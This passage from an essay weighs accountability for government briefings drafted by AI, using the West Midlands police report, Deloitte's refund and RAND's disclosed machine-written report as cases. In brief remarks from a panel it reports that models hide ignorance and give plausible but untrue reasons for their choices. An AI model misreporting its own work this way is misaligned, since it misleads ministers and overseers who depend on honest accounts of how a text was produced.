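Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and linked only one, the invented match, to AI. The report also said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river in Amsterdam. Dutch police said the person in the water was a Maccabi fan, apparently thrown into a canal by a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke blamed confirmation bias and found that some material had bypassed the force's own intelligence checks. Most of the listed errors were therefore the kind staff have always made, and several seem more damaging than the invented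 match.

*The Sunday Times* spoke to the Dutch police and published its doubts on 23 November, more than two weeks after the match. MPs then questioned the chief constable, Craig Guildford, who said the force had not used AI. He later admitted in a letter to the MPs that it had, Computing reported. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he is to retire. Parliament could question someone clearly responsible, but it got a wrong answer about how the report was written.

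### What a human author supplies

An official who wrote a note himself knows some of what he left out. He remembers setting aside the claimants' letters and can tell the minister if she asks. But in the benefit example he only skimmed the annexes, so he might not know about the table either. AI can probably tell her as much about the omissions as he can if the office has kept a complete file for it to search, and it may do better six months later, when he has changed jobs.

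A model is less able than a staff member to account for its choices. NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026) describes a panel of intelligence specialists organised by a University of Virginia institute. One panellist, Amy McAuliffe, said AI can't yet explain its decisions and reasoning. Another, Rebecca Hersman, pointed out that models are reluctant to reveal that they don't know an answer. If the minister asks why the table is missing, a model will probably give her a plausible reason, but it may not be the real one.

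People also make up reasons afterwards, or lose the evidence. The West Midlands officer who spoke to the Dutch police threw away his handwritten notes of the meeting, but Cooke's inspectors could interview the Dutch police too and compare the accounts. A log of the pages a model read could provide a similar check, though inspectors might still not learn why the model left one out.

An official may also worry that colleagues will remember a bad briefing. A model has no reputation of its own to protect, and its supplier will rarely hear about a single bad one.

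An official can also object in writing, resign, or report wrongdoing to an auditor. A model can flag a problem, and an office could send the model's warnings to someone outside the team. But whoever controls the model's instructions could stop that, and few departments would knowingly let their drafting tool contact a newspaper. Human dissent isn't dependable either, particularly after dismissals like those Curlee describes in American intelligence. Still, an official can dissent even if nobody has set up a procedure for it.

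### What American analysts must do

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets five standards for analysts at American intelligence agencies. Their analysis must be objective, be independent of political considerations, be timely, draw on all available sources, and follow nine rules of tradecraft.

Under these rules, analysts should describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. They should consider alternative explanations and say whether a judgment has changed since earlier reports. The rules also define terms such as "likely", which means a probability of 55% to 80%. If a note on the benefit trial followed these rules and included the line "error rates in the trial were low", it would also have to mention that the supplier ran the test and that the figure for fluctuating illnesses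 came from 90 people.

Most of the nine rules concern the text itself, so a model could follow them, possibly more consistently than a tired analyst. Other parts of the directive assume a person did the work. Analysts who suspect bias or political pressure can take their concerns to an independent ombuds, who must normally keep them confidential. They must first try their own agency's procedures, unless they think these won't protect their confidentiality. A model can't use this process, and an official who signs its draft without reading the sources may not know there is anything to complain about.

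*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) proposed amending the directive to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. McMahon, an American intelligence analyst, also saw a difficulty with asking analysts to declare their use of AI, because they may not know when AI helped produce the findings they build on.

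The directive also lends some support to the sceptical reply that human authors are often anonymous and seldom punished. It doesn't require a report to name its author, and it sets no penalty for a bad one. Agencies grade samples of their reports and use the results mainly to improve training. Many ministers probably don't know who wrote the notes they read, and many people who write misleading notes may never hear about the consequences. However, a minister's office can still call an author she doesn't know by name, and his manager knows who he is and can ask him where a figure came from.

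### Answering for text that AI wrote

Organisations can still answer for a text when AI wrote some of it. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Deloitte's Australian firm would refund part of its fee for a government report with alleged AI-generated errors. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Its subject, a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare, was similar to that of the minister's benefit trial.

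The department had published the report with these errors in July. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, said he had alerted the media. CFO Dive puts the refund at over A$97,000 on a contract of about A$440,000, or around 22%. The department said the substance of the review still stood. The Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) records that senators discussed the report and its use of AI at a hearing with the department on 9 October.

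The firm paid and the department had to answer questions only after an outsider, Rudge, had read the report. Rudge could read it because the department had put it on its website, but outsiders don't see a confidential note to a minister.

RAND, an American research organisation, disclosed its use of AI from the start. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say their prose was "primarily machine-generated". The lead researcher gave several models a structured outline, and the team then corrected the drafts over dozens of rounds. They found wrong publication dates, misattributed quotes, papers that didn't exist and claims that overstated their sources' confidence. At the end, each of the four authors independently checked every reference, and they take responsibility for any remaining errors.

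This is close to the best version of a signed AI draft. Readers know who is responsible, how the team worked and what sorts of mistakes to look for. But the report took three months to draft and then went through peer review, while the minister needs her note by Friday. Sarma and colleagues believe AI made their work quicker and more rigorous, though they didn't compare it with a report written by people alone.

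Checking every reference also can't reveal an important paper the models left out. The RAND team had to rely on what they already knew about the field to catch such omissions. An official new to the benefits department would have much less of that knowledge.

### Signing without reading

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does if they can predict and control it. Matthias argued that when a machine learns, its maker and its user may both lack that control, so it would be unfair to blame either. If a model leaves the table out of the note on the benefit trial, the model's developer has never heard of the file, and the official didn't choose to omit anything.

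A contract can close part of this gap. Deloitte refunded the money even though no individual had publicly taken the blame for the invented references. But a refund doesn't explain why an error happened or help a minister who has already acted on it.

A department might try to close the rest of the gap by having an official sign every note. This could put the official in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system he barely controls. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. An official who has to clear 48 notes in a day is in that position. Guildford was not in that position, because he ran the force and could have found out how his officers had written the report.

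The threat of blame might still be useful if it made the official read the file. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But an official with ten minutes for a 400-page file can't read it all, however accountable they feel.

Even with enough time, an official who signs a note may have little selfish reason to read the file behind it. Suppose reading the file takes a day, 3% of notes are misleading, and he catches 80% of those when he reads the file. Suppose also that outsiders eventually expose one in ten of the misleading notes he would otherwise sign. Reading then saves him from exposure about once in 417 notes (0.03 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24%). If he cared only about himself, he would read the files only if exposure was worse for him than 417 days of work. Most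 officials have better motives, but a department that relies on signatures depends on those motives.

The same arithmetic applies to staff who write their own notes, so fear of exposure probably isn't what makes them careful, which is a good reason not to put much weight on an author's reputation. But an official has to read at least part of the file to write a note, whatever the penalty for getting it wrong, and he can sign a model's note without opening the file. If he signs without reading the file, the minister can blame him for mistakes, but he knows no more about the table than she does.

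An office can find out how common this is by questioning the people who sign. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar check for AI companies, called a comprehension audit. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company would have to hold back anything that depends on the work. Auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces of work gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of all the work would fail, but it takes 90 audits if only 5% would.

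The proposal is new, and those who made it have no real-world experience with it. Auditing a two-page briefing could be much simpler than auditing an AI company's research. The auditor would need to read the file first, and could then ask the official who signed the briefing what is in the annexes.
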